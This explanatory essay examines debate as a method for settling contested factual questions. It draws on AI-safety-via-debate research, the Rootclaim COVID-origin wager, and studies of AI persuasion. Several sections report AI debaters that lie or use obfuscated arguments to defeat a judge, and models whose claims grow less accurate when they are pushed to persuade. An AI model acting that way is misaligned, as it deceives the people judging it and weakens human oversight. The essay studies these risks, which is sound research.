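# Debate as a way to settle contested empirical questions, and what AI-assisted structured analysis could add

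## What debate is meant to do for a disputed question of fact

In a debate, two sides argue for opposed answers to a question before a judge, who decides between them. Common-law courts try cases this way, and since 2018 artificial intelligence researchers have studied debate as a way for people to check the answers of AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Debate is one form of adjudication, which means reaching a verdict on a dispute through a procedure that neither side controls.

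Much of the interest in debate concerns contested empirical questions, which are questions of fact that informed people disagree about and that no available observation settles outright. The origin of COVID-19 is one example. The virus may have reached humans through an animal at a market or through a laboratory. In 2024 two men staked $100,000 each on a debate about it, which Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*.

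Disputes over values are different, because two people could agree about every fact of the outbreak and still disagree about whether governments should fund risky research on viruses. Debate is also unnecessary when a known measurement would give the answer. For example, testing a stored blood sample for antibodies is quicker than arguing about whether it contains them.

Debate is useful only where evidence exists but falls short of proof. Sourbut and Jacobson (2026), in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, discuss the COVID-19 question alongside two others: whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, could make a black hole that destroys the Earth, and whether eggs are good to eat. They regard the black-hole question as essentially closed. With eggs, much of the difficulty is deciding what to ask (good for whom, and in what amount?). Irving, Christiano and Amodei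 (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, which proposed debate between AI systems as a way to train them, note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden.

### The parts of a debate

A debate has six parts: a question, debaters, evidence, an exchange, a judge and a verdict. The question has to allow opposed answers. The debaters argue for those answers, either from conviction or because an organiser assigned them. The evidence is whatever the debaters can put before the judge, and whether the judge can check it matters a good deal. The exchange is the arguing itself, under rules about order, length, medium and questions. The judge is one person or several, with some prior beliefs and some expertise. The verdict may be a bare choice between the answers or a probability.

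A productive debate tends to narrow to a crux, a smaller disagreement whose resolution would substantially change the parties' answers to the main question. If two engineers disagree about why a bridge fell, and learning the strength of the steel would change both their minds, then the strength of the steel is a crux. Experimenters test whether having two sides helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which may be true or false.

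### Why a clash of advocates might find the truth

John Stuart Mill makes the general case for hearing both sides in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that people's judgment deserves trust only because discussion and experience can correct it, and that experience alone is not enough because someone has to work out how to interpret it. In mathematics all the argument is on one side, but on other subjects finding the truth requires weighing conflicting reasons, and a person who has heard only one side cannot do that. Mill also thought that people have to hear the opposing view from those who believe it and "do their very utmost" for it, rather than from a teacher's summary.

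The adversarial trial turns this advice into an institution. Gentzkow and Kamenica, two economists, place free speech and the adversarial courts in one long tradition, which holds that competition brings out more information. Together with the later work on AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each side wins by exposing the other's errors, so each looks for them harder than a neutral inquirer would.
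2. A false claim is harder to defend than a true one, because its defender has to keep explaining away facts that fit the truth without effort.
3. Between debaters of similar ability, then, the side with the true answer should usually win.
4. The judge has only to recognise an error after someone has pointed it out, which takes less knowledge than finding it.

If all this holds, a judge who knows much less than the debaters can still reach a better verdict by hearing them than by deciding alone.

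The claim about searching has some experimental support. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys in a stabbing case where the only issue was self-defence. The students bought facts from the experimenter at a rising price and then chose which ones to pass to the court. Half had instructions to serve a client and half to help the court. When three-quarters of the facts went against their side, the clients' attorneys bought more facts: 24.5 or 27.5 on average, depending on the opponent's role, against 19.0 or 21.5 for the court's attorneys. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups' purchases did not differ significantly. The clients' attorneys then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, whereas the court's attorneys passed on nearly the same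 mix they had found. Partisans may therefore search harder when the evidence is against them, but the judge sees the evidence for both sides only if both sides search.

The case for debate depends mainly on the claim that falsehood is harder to defend than truth. Irving and colleagues write that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. They illustrate it with a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat and the judge does not. The honest player points to a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed that the photograph shows a dog, says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that a blade of grass should also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the liar needs another explanation. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice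 at the board game Go, who cannot tell which of two expert moves is better but can see who won once the experts have played the game out.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the choice of a restaurant or of an immigration policy as examples where misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had three copies of one AI model judge a debate and then discuss it. A judge that alone held the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, compared with 17.7% for a judge that alone held the wrong answer. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. These results concern discussion among judges, so they are only indirect evidence against the claim about debaters.

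The argument also needs premises that its defenders do not always state, including one about the parties' interests. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed parties who try to sway a decision-maker with verifiable information. They found that if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, like the judge whom debate is supposed to help, competition is not generally enough to bring out everything relevant unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

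Debaters who cannot forge evidence can still withhold it. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but soon added that a lawyer can use it to make truth look like falsehood. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, modelled cross-examiners who try to show that the other party has withheld evidence. If that party's own counsel cannot follow with further questions, verdicts tend to get worse. Errors shift from favouring one side to favouring the other, and both sides have less reason to gather evidence because it is less likely to win the case. Allowing the further questions reduces errors for a given body of evidence, but both sides still have less reason to gather it.

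Debate also needs a judge who is willing to change their mind. Irving and colleagues worry that someone who already believes a false claim may keep believing it whatever the other debater replies. A debater's failure to refute an argument must be evidence for the opponent's position. On the original proposal, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), it could count as reliable proof. That inference fails for an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument known to contain a flaw that neither side can locate. Debate also requires that one of the two answers be right. Mill thought conflicting doctrines more often "share the truth between them", in which case a judge who must pick a winner will be partly wrong either way.

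### Four tests of whether debate works

People who say that debate works, or that it does not, may mean any of four things. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are true. Calibration is how closely judges' stated confidence matches how often they are right, so a well-calibrated judge who says "80%" on a hundred occasions is right on about eighty of them. Repeatability means getting the same verdict when other people debate and judge the same question. Acceptance means that the losing side changes its mind, or at least agrees that the test was fair. A procedure can pass one of these and fail another. For example, judges who share a prejudice can all reach the same wrong verdict.

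Carro and colleagues had people with no relevant expertise read short debates between two copies of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, about little-known scientific and technological developments. The share who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate, below the 50% expected from guessing, to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, the share changed little (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Of the judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, compared with 61.3% of everyone in the same pool. These judges were still overconfident, though, if their ratings are read as percentages.

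For repeatability the COVID-19 debate gives a warning. Six people who followed or took part in it worked out their own odds, and by Astral Codex Ten's count the results spanned 23 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1 followed by 23 zeros. (These were separate calculations from largely the same evidence, which is not quite the same as running the debate six times.)

Expecting both sides to accept a debate's result may be unrealistic. Mill expected the collision of opinions to help the "disinterested bystander" and thought that it often hardened the partisans. The losing side in the COVID-19 debate ended with a higher probability for its own answer than it had at the start. People do seem to like adversarial procedures, but they can like a procedure and still reject its result. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects invariably prefer adversarial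 procedures to inquisitorial ones, in which the judge leads the investigation, whichever kind their own country uses.

Of the four, accuracy matters most and is the hardest to measure, because scoring a verdict requires the true answer, and nobody has it for a contested empirical question. Saar Wilf, the entrepreneur who lost the COVID-19 debate, offers to settle his bets by waiting if the answer will eventually come out, and by debate only if it will not. When a bet is settled by debate, then, no later event will show whether the judges erred. Calibration is also hard to measure, because it requires many known answers. People can directly test only repeatability and acceptance in such a dispute, and a verdict can pass both tests and still be wrong.

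Experimenters therefore use questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten topics. Known answers make the scores unambiguous, but the results may not apply to contested questions. When a question is already settled, the debater with the true answer can usually cite nearly decisive evidence, which neither debater has in a contested dispute. A procedure could score well in these experiments and still do badly on open questions.

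### Weighing evidence: the Bayes factor

When no single piece of evidence decides the matter, the judge has to combine several weak ones. Irving and colleagues saw this as difficult because refuting one weak point does not refute an argument that rests on many. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point. The Bayes factor, a common measure of how much a piece of evidence should count, is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

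Suppose someone wakes up and wonders whether it rained in the night. At this time of year it rains on one night in five, so the odds of rain are 1 to 4. The pavement is wet. After a rainy night it is wet nine times in ten, and after a dry night one time in ten, because the council sometimes washes the street. The Bayes factor is 0.9 divided by 0.1, which is 9. The rule is to multiply:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor = 1/4 × 9 = 9/4

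Odds of 9 to 4 correspond to a probability of 9/13, or about 69%.

Looking at only one hypothesis can easily mislead. The fact that pavement is rarely wet after a dry night does not, by itself, show that it rained. If pavement usually dried before morning, so that it was wet one time in ten after rain and one time in ten after a dry night, the factor would be 1 and wet pavement would not be evidence of rain. Another mistake is to ignore model error, the chance that the reasoning behind a probability is wrong. Someone might calculate that pavement is wet after only one dry night in a million, but the chance that they forgot about burst pipes is far greater than that, and the factor should allow for it.

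### Why debate might need a structured analysis

A structured analysis is a record of claims, their sources, and how they support or conflict with one another, which people can search and amend. A claim graph is a structured analysis that stores claims as points joined by links such as "supports", "contradicts" or "depends on". Each claim should carry its provenance, meaning where it came from, who made it, when, and on what data. An entry might record that a patient fell ill on 8 December, with links to the report that gave this date and to an interview that puts it at 16 December. Some people think debate will need such a record because debating live demands a lot of memory. The losing side in the COVID-19 debate complained, as Sourbut and Jacobson note, that the format favoured whoever had memorised more. With a shared record, a judge could look up a disputed date, trace a conclusion back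 to the claims it depends on, and see whether the debaters had resolved a crux or failed to address it. The next pair of debaters would not have to start over. Sourbut and Jacobson hope that AI can do much of the work of building one. The record would not supply evidence that nobody collected, and a judge with a fixed opinion could ignore it as easily as they could ignore a speech.

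## The $100,000 debate on the origin of COVID-19

### The wager

The debate came out of Rootclaim's standing offer to bet $100,000 on several of its published conclusions. Saar Wilf, who sold a fraud-detection company to PayPal for $169 million in 2008, founded Rootclaim to answer disputed questions by calculating probabilities. Rootclaim modeled the offer on the magician James Randi's million-dollar prize for anyone who could show paranormal powers in a laboratory. It argues that onlookers can tell which side is more confident by which will risk money. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objects that most people lack the time, courage and tolerance for risk to accept such an offer, even when they are right. Rootclaim also has to rely on judges, whereas Randi could test his claimants directly.

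Rootclaim put the probability that COVID-19 came from an accidental lab leak at 89%, according to *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins*, written before the debate. Peter Miller, who describes himself as a physics student, programmer and mountaineer, took the bet after Wilf discussed the subject in the comments on Alexander's blog. Miller staked a large part of his savings and had never debated before. He estimated that a fair-minded judge would side with him 80% of the time, so the chance of two judges both ruling against him was 4% (0.2 × 0.2), assuming, as he noted, that their votes were independent. Both judges would hear the same debaters, so his real risk was probably higher.

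The two men advertised for judges on a Reddit forum for Alexander's readers and agreed on two. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. The debaters paid each judge $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. Alexander held the stakes for a fee of $1,000, which he disclosed. Other challenges have stalled before the parties agreed on judges. Wilf and Steve Kirsch, a multimillionaire who campaigns against vaccines, had spent a year trying without success.

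The debate ran to about 15 hours of video in three sessions. In each session, each side argued for an hour and a half, and then both spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. The first session covered the early cases. The second covered the virus's genes, and the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin argued in Wilf's place, while Miller spoke for himself in all three sessions. The third covered how much each piece of evidence should count and ended with closing arguments.

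### The case for the market

Miller argued that the virus reached people from animals at the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan. The first five officially confirmed patients were vendors there, and about half of the first 40 patients had a link to the market. Inside the market, cases and positive samples clustered towards the corner where traders sold wildlife, including raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses. Miller said a virus from a laboratory could have surfaced first at any of thousands of busy places in the city.

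He also relied on the virus's family tree. Early samples fall into two groups, lineage A and lineage B, which differ by two mutations. Lineage A is closer to the related bat viruses and so is probably older. Yet lineage B caused about twice as many cases and showed more genetic variety, which suggests that it began spreading among people first. Miller proposed that the virus had already split in two among farmed raccoon dogs, and that animals at the market then infected people twice, a few days apart. The first known cases of lineage A came from a neighbourhood close to the market. He thought it would be a bizarre coincidence for a laboratory virus to split into two lineages that both turned up first around the same market.

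Wilf answered that the other half of the early patients had no known link to the market. He said doctors had also been looking for market patients and would have missed others. He argued that the virus was already spreading unnoticed when someone carried it into the market, a crowded, badly ventilated building where it spread faster. He pointed to later outbreaks in Chinese seafood markets, such as Xinfadi in Beijing, that did not come from wildlife. Miller replied that imported frozen fish had started the Xinfadi outbreak. He added that cases at Huanan had doubled about every three and a half days, the virus's normal rate, so the market had not sped up its spread.

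Deigin gave a simpler account of the lineages, in which lineage A came first and spread unnoticed, lineage B evolved from it in people, and someone then took lineage B to the market. All the known market patients had lineage B, although investigators found lineage A in one sample from the market itself.

### The case for the laboratory

The argument for a leak also starts from a coincidence of location. Wuhan has the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which Alexander calls Asia's biggest coronavirus laboratory. The virus's closest known relatives come from bats in Laos, almost two thousand miles away. Wilf calculated from population figures that about 1.5% of natural outbreaks of this kind would begin in Wuhan. Miller estimated 3% and later said it could be as high as 10% because the city was a hub of the wildlife trade.

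The other main point concerns the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the virus's spike protein that the human enzyme furin can cut, which helps the virus infect cells in the airways. Deigin said none of the roughly 1,500 other known viruses in its family had such a site. Most of the differences between the COVID-19 virus and BANAL-52, its closest known relative, are scattered changes to single genetic letters, but the furin site is a block of 12 extra letters. In a 2018 proposal called DEFUSE, the Wuhan institute and the University of North Carolina applied for money to add furin sites to bat coronaviruses. Deigin thought the institute had gone ahead with the work, under weak safety precautions, and that the virus had escaped.

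Miller replied that DEFUSE was never funded and that the engineering would have been done in North Carolina. The institute regularly published lists of its viruses, the last of them in mid-2019, and none was close enough to SARS-CoV-2 to serve as a starting point. The furin site was also a strange choice for an engineer, because nobody had used that version before, virologists would have expected it to work poorly, and a better one was standard. Natural coronaviruses do sometimes gain insertions of about this length. Deigin answered that laboratories often hold unpublished viruses, and that researchers might pick an unusual site to test it or to make the virus easier to track.

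### A dispute about early cases

Many of the exchanges were about much smaller points, and some took a lot of work to check. Wilf mentioned reports of 92 possible COVID-19 cases from before the market outbreak. If even a few were real, the market was probably not the source. Miller replied that investigators had looked into all 92 and found that none were COVID-19.

Alexander later reviewed the investigation in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*. A World Health Organization study had started with 76,253 records of fever and respiratory illness from Wuhan hospitals. Doctors narrowed these to 92 that could have been COVID-19, and a further review rejected every one. The investigators tested blood from 67 of those patients and found no antibodies. But they took the blood more than a year after the illnesses, when antibodies could have faded, and they wrote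 that they could not rule out earlier spread. So Miller was right that nobody had confirmed an early case, but his claim that none of the patients had the disease was slightly stronger than the study's conclusion.

Stored blood provides better evidence against early spread. According to Alexander, researchers tested samples that some 30,000 people had donated in autumn 2019 and found no antibodies to the virus. Miller also argued against early spread from growth rates. If infections doubled every three and a half days, a virus that started a month earlier would have caused about 256 times as many. Wilf objected that the virus might have spread more slowly at first.

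### The verdicts

The judges decided separately, and each could have declared a draw. Both chose natural origin, so Miller won the bet. Stansifer's written decision was about 30,000 words long, and van Treuren's was about 10,000.

Each judge calculated the odds. Figures listed in a reader's comment that Astral Codex Ten reprinted work out at roughly 1,300 to 1 against a laboratory leak for Stansifer and 300 to 1 for van Treuren. Neither judge put much trust in these numbers. Stansifer, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, doubted that the calculation was "even an appropriate way" to estimate the probability. He attempted one because it seemed fair after he had criticised Rootclaim's calculation at length. Van Treuren wrote that methods of this kind "maximize legibility, not objectivity". He also reasoned through the question intuitively, and was relieved when the two answers matched.

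The true origin of COVID-19 is not known, so the nearest check on the verdict's accuracy is outside opinion, which at the time also leaned towards natural origin. Forecasters at the Good Judgment Project, which studies people with unusually good records of prediction, gave natural origin a final probability of 75%, and 168 scientists surveyed in 47 countries also favoured it overall. This agreement is some evidence that the verdict was right, but the forecasters named the debate as one of ten sources they found especially interesting, so their opinion was not fully independent of it.

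The judges' odds of 300 to 1 and 1,300 to 1 were much higher than the forecasters' 3 to 1. If the forecasters were about right, the judges were far too confident, even if their verdict was correct.

The two judges reached the same verdict without conferring, which is some evidence that the result is repeatable. But they had watched the same debate, and Miller declined Wilf's offer of a second one.

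The debate was least successful at getting its result accepted. Wilf said he respected the judges and appreciated their work, but that they had reached the wrong conclusion. He also asked them to correct what he saw as mistakes in their written statements, which delayed the announcement of the result.

### Who changed their mind

Alexander's probability for natural origin rose from about 50% to 90%. Miller had started out neutral or leaning slightly towards a leak, but his own research had changed his mind years before he met Wilf. Rootclaim was more confident of a leak after the debate than before it, and now puts the probability of one at 94%.

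Wilf (2024) replied to Alexander on 1 April 2024 in *COVID origins debate*, arguing that the case for natural origin depended entirely on the cluster of cases at the market. Without that cluster, he said, Alexander's own figures would put the probability of a lab leak at 94%. This is close to naming a crux, and the two men argued about it directly. Wilf said that markets were not an obvious place to expect a virus to pass from animals to people, but Alexander found scientific papers from 2004 and 2006 that had warned of exactly that. Alexander also asked why weeks of hidden spread had produced no cluster around a café or workplace. Neither persuaded the other, and Alexander still put the probability of natural origin at 90%.

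The two sides also disagreed about new evidence that emerged after the debate. A Chinese team reported a virus from Shanghai that seemed to be halfway between lineages A and B, which would suggest that one had evolved from the other in people. Early drafts of DEFUSE also came out, with a comment telling the Chinese scientists that they would get to do some of the laboratory work. Wilf and Deigin thought both helped their side. Miller answered that the Shanghai virus might have mutated back towards the older form later, and that the work in the drafts was not the kind needed to make the COVID-19 virus.

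### What the prediction markets did

Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, hosted a market on who would win the debate. It opened at about 70% for the laboratory side and moved towards Miller as the videos came out. Alexander suspects that some of the later movement came from hints in the debaters' behaviour.

Another market, Manifold's *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?*, is on the origin itself. The probability of a laboratory origin reached 86% in 2023 and was 72% at one point before the debate. It fell 13 points when the debate was released and another 12 when Alexander's article came out in early 2024, then stayed at about 50% until mid-2025. It had fallen to 27% by February 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2026* (2026), and was 25% in April. Alexander thinks the discovery of a furin cleavage site in a bat coronavirus may explain some of the later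 fall, but the fall began before the discovery.

These prices are weak evidence about where the virus came from. The market pays out only once its creator is at least 98% confident of an answer and expects no more relevant evidence soon, which may never happen. In an ordinary prediction market, someone who knows better than the crowd can buy underpriced shares and collect when the question is resolved. Here, traders may profit only by selling to someone else, so they have a reason to guess what other people will come to believe. Alexander calls the market "barely more than a fancy poll". Still, the drops suggest that the debate and his article changed opinions among Manifold users.

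### Rootclaim's complaints about the format

Wilf complained that live video gave Miller an advantage by rewarding memory and quick thinking. Miller seemed to remember every detail of every study and often had slides ready for a challenge before anyone made it. In his closing argument, Wilf conceded that Miller "probably knows the best in the world on origins at this point". He thought Miller was winning small disputes while the judges lost sight of the larger picture. Alexander had some sympathy with this but thought Wilf never clearly explained what the larger picture was. Both sides were using the same kind of evidence, and Alexander thought only Miller's held up under questioning.

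Wilf also wanted more feedback from the judges. He had not expected them to calculate probabilities, and he saw their reasoning too late to answer it. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024), he argued that he had deliberately given cautious numbers while Miller gave extreme ones. When the judges could not decide who was right, he said, they took something like an average, which favoured Miller. But both judges described their calculations as secondary, which is evidence against his explanation. Alexander later apologised for presenting Miller's most extreme figures as serious, when Miller had been mocking large numbers that Wilf had used in the debate.

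Rootclaim's current terms move most of the debate into writing:

- The two sides work in a shared document for 30 days after their opening statements, taking turns of 48 hours. Each side replies beside the claim it disputes.
- The judges can comment after every turn, so the debaters find out early what is troubling them.
- The word limit falls by 30% each time, for example from 10,000 to 7,000 and then 4,900, so that neither side can win by flooding the document.
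- A live debate follows, and the debaters may not introduce new information in it unless the judges ask for it or both sides agree.
- If both judges choose the same side, it takes the pool after expenses. Otherwise the two sides split it.

Alexander supported the move to text and the extra feedback, but he doubted they would have changed the result. Writing would help a debater who needs time to look something up. It would do less to offset the difference in preparation, and Wilf himself said that Miller had put in far more time.

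Another rule may make the verdicts less reliable. The judges must not check sources themselves and must leave each side to catch the other's mistakes. In 2024 van Treuren and Stansifer spent much of their time outside the sessions checking what the debaters had told them. Under the new rules, a false claim that the opponent missed would probably stand.

### Where the question stands in 2026

Miller's case relied heavily on two scientific papers from 2022, and critics have since challenged both. One, by Jonathan Pekar and colleagues, concluded that the virus had probably entered the human population at least twice. Econ Journal Watch's *Michael Weissman on Lab Leak and Science* describes an error in that paper's statistics. Weissman, a physicist, finds that correcting the error makes a single introduction more likely than two. A commenter on Manifold replies that Weissman is comparing different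 hypotheses from the ones in the paper. If Weissman is right, Miller's argument from the two lineages is much weaker, but a single infection at the market would still be a natural origin.

The other paper, by Michael Worobey and colleagues, used the locations of cases and samples to trace the outbreak to the market. *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable* (Weissman, 2026) argues that the virus first infected people earlier and somewhere else. This is the more serious challenge because it concerns the market cluster, which Wilf and Alexander disagreed about most. Alexander had already answered an earlier version of this argument. Weissman expected patients without a known market link to live further from the market than those with one, but they lived closer. Alexander replied that vendors could have infected people in nearby restaurants, while shoppers from distant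 districts carried the virus home.

Other research favours the market. A paper in the journal *Cell* in September 2024 concluded from genetic evidence that the pandemic most likely began with animals sold there. Florence Débarre, one of its authors, told the Washington Post that the results were consistent with the animals being infected, but "we cannot prove that they were" (quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Again Link Covid Pandemic Origin to Wuhan Market Animals*). The furin site in a bat coronavirus also makes it more plausible that such a site could evolve naturally.

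Official opinion in the United States has moved towards a leak. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory as the origin. The intelligence agencies are less certain and still divided. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the leak theory, quotes an intelligence memo of 17 January 2025 that became public through a lawsuit in 2026. According to the memo, the CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in thinking a research-related incident more likely, the FBI with moderate confidence and the other two with low confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still thought natural contact with an animal more likely.

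In June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released 67 more records and accused Anthony Fauci, a former senior US health official, of funding the research that caused the pandemic. Lyons-Weiler, who has argued for a laboratory origin since 2020, welcomes the release in *Tulsi Gabbard Opened the Fauci Files* (2026). But he concedes that the records do not identify a first infected worker or an ancestral virus, or show how an accident happened.

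The question therefore remains open. According to a 2023 intelligence memo quoted by Hart, evidence that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would significantly support a lab leak, but nobody has produced such evidence. An infected animal from the market would be similarly important evidence for a market origin, but the Chinese authorities killed the market's animals within weeks of the virus's discovery and, according to Astral Codex Ten, did not test any of the raccoon dogs first.

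## How debaters' skill and incentives affect the verdict

Miller prepared far more than Wilf for the COVID-19 debate, and nobody can say how much of his win came from preparation rather than evidence. Judges face this problem in any debate, because most of what they learn about the evidence comes from debaters who are trying to win.

### Ways to win without being right

A debater can mislead a judge without saying anything false, by choosing which evidence to show. Wilf and Miller both relied on samples investigators had collected at the Huanan market. According to Astral Codex Ten, Wilf cited Jesse Bloom's analysis of which animals' DNA turned up most often alongside the virus, in which raccoon dogs ranked near the bottom. Miller cited the raccoon-dog shop and the drain leading out of it, which had some of the highest rates of positive samples. He added that Bloom's list could hardly be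 right, because the animal at the top was a fish that cannot catch COVID-19.

A judge who heard only one of these men would have misunderstood what the samples showed. The best protection is an opponent who knows the same data. If the opponent may not know it, the rules can require both sides to share what they have found before the debate, including evidence that hurts their case. Judges can also ask each debater for the best evidence against their own side, though neither measure helps with evidence that nobody looked for.

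Another way to win is to make claims faster than the opponent can answer them. Critics call this a Gish gallop, after the creationist debater Duane Gish. If a false claim takes ten seconds to make and five minutes to refute, a debater with ten minutes can make 60 of them, and an opponent with the same ten minutes can answer two. Limits on length help, especially if they tighten as the debate goes on, as Rootclaim's now do. The opponent can also refute one or two glaring errors and then point out the tactic to the judge. This relies on the judge assuming that the remaining claims are just as bad, which is unfair to an honest debater whose case rests on many small points.

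Extreme numbers can also beat cautious ones, as Wilf complained after losing. Suppose one debater says that a piece of evidence favours his side by 3 to 1, and the other says that it favours hers by 1,000 to 1. A judge who cannot tell who is right might settle on the middle, which for ratios is the geometric mean:

√(1,000 × 1/3) ≈ 18

The judge then counts the evidence as 18 to 1 in favor of the debater who gave the bigger number. If the first debater had also said 1,000 to 1, the two numbers would have cancelled out. Splitting the difference therefore gives both sides a reason to exaggerate.

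Confidence seems to persuade people even without numbers. Imperfect Cognitions' *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which people tried to convince others that they had done well on an intellectual test. Those whose confidence the experimenters had raised were more persuasive, both in what they said and in how they came across. A cautious debater facing an extreme number can ask what assumptions it rests on and name an ordinary way it could be wrong. Judges can protect themselves by demanding a reason for every number and making their own estimate before they hear either side's.

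Preparation may be the hardest advantage to remove. Deigin, arguing for a laboratory leak, pointed to a few virus samples that seemed to fall between lineages A and B. Miller knew that the same software had processed all of them, and that it filled gaps in a genetic sequence with the most likely letter. He also noticed that the samples included two different "intermediate" forms, when at most one could be real. Deigin's point would probably have stood against an opponent who had not studied the software.

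Preparation is partly a good thing, since people who study a question for longer tend to find more of what is true. But a judge often cannot tell whether a claim went unanswered because it was correct or because the opponent had not read enough. Exchanging evidence in advance and allowing time to look things up narrow the gap in preparation, and debating in teams may too.

### Whether debaters believe what they argue

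A judge might hope to tell from a debater's sincerity which side is right. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) tested how arguing for a side affects a person's own beliefs. They ran field experiments at four international debating competitions, two held in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and had been debating for more than two years on average. In each round the organisers announced a motion and assigned sides at random. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without research, and then debated for an hour.

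The researchers surveyed the debaters at the start of the competition and again just before and after each debate. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, they asked how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. If true, this would help the side supporting the motion. To measure confidence in a side's case, they asked how likely that side was to win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, so that debaters were not rating their own skill.

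Debaters could win money for accurate answers. If a debater gave a statement a probability of r per cent, the chance of winning the prize was

1 − (R − r/100)²

where R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Under this rule people do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks a statement 70% likely has a 79% chance of the prize if they say 70, but only a 70% chance if they say 100.

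Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters who would later argue for and against a motion held the same beliefs about the facts at the start of the competition. After 15 minutes of preparation, those supporting the motion gave convenient facts a probability 7.2 percentage points higher than their opponents did, and their confidence in their side's case was 5.9 points higher. An hour of debate did little to close these gaps. The gap in factual beliefs fell to 5.1 points, a change that could have been due to chance. The gap in confidence, which the researchers measured again only at the online competitions, went from 6.9 to 7.9 points. Debaters had been listening, since the number of opposing arguments they could think of rose from 2.8 to 3.5. When the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day, the gap was still 4.1 points.

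Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about the facts as less experienced ones, but no less in their confidence. Some of the bias seems to come from preparing only one side of the case. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and the researchers estimate that this imbalance explains 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence. (These estimates depend on strong assumptions about cause and effect.)

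With money at stake for accuracy, the debaters still reported beliefs that leaned towards their randomly assigned side, so they were not simply pretending. A judge should therefore treat conviction as weak evidence, because some of it can come from fifteen minutes spent preparing a speech. Debaters' own probabilities may also be biased, even when they are honest. The effect is small, though. A gap of seven points leaves most of a person's opinion unchanged, and the average effect was about a fifth of what earlier laboratory studies had found.

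Wilf and Miller chose their sides, so these experiments do not measure what happened to them. Both stood to win or lose money on the result, and Rootclaim had also published its conclusion. Rootclaim's confidence in a leak rose after it lost. This could be self-persuasion or an honest response to new evidence, and an outsider has no good way to tell which.

### Experiments on persuasion by AI

AI makes it easier to study debating skill separately from belief, because researchers can have one model argue for either side and change its instructions. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate briefly online against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age or politics. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive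 than human opponents 64.4% of the time. The original paper credited much of this to the personal details, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error and found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the details.

More persuasive arguments can be less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk about political issues with one of 19 models, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, more than any other strategy they tried, including storytelling and moral appeals. A plain instruction to be persuasive shifted opinions by 8.3 points. But the instruction to use facts and evidence also made the models' claims less accurate.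 For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that falsehood was not what persuaded people. A more likely explanation for the link between persuasion and inaccuracy is that a model pushed to produce more facts starts to run out of good ones. The researchers also generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. In open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Rewarding debaters only for winning may therefore make them less accurate, even if nobody intends to deceive.

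*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than AI did. Forty-three of them later spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance.

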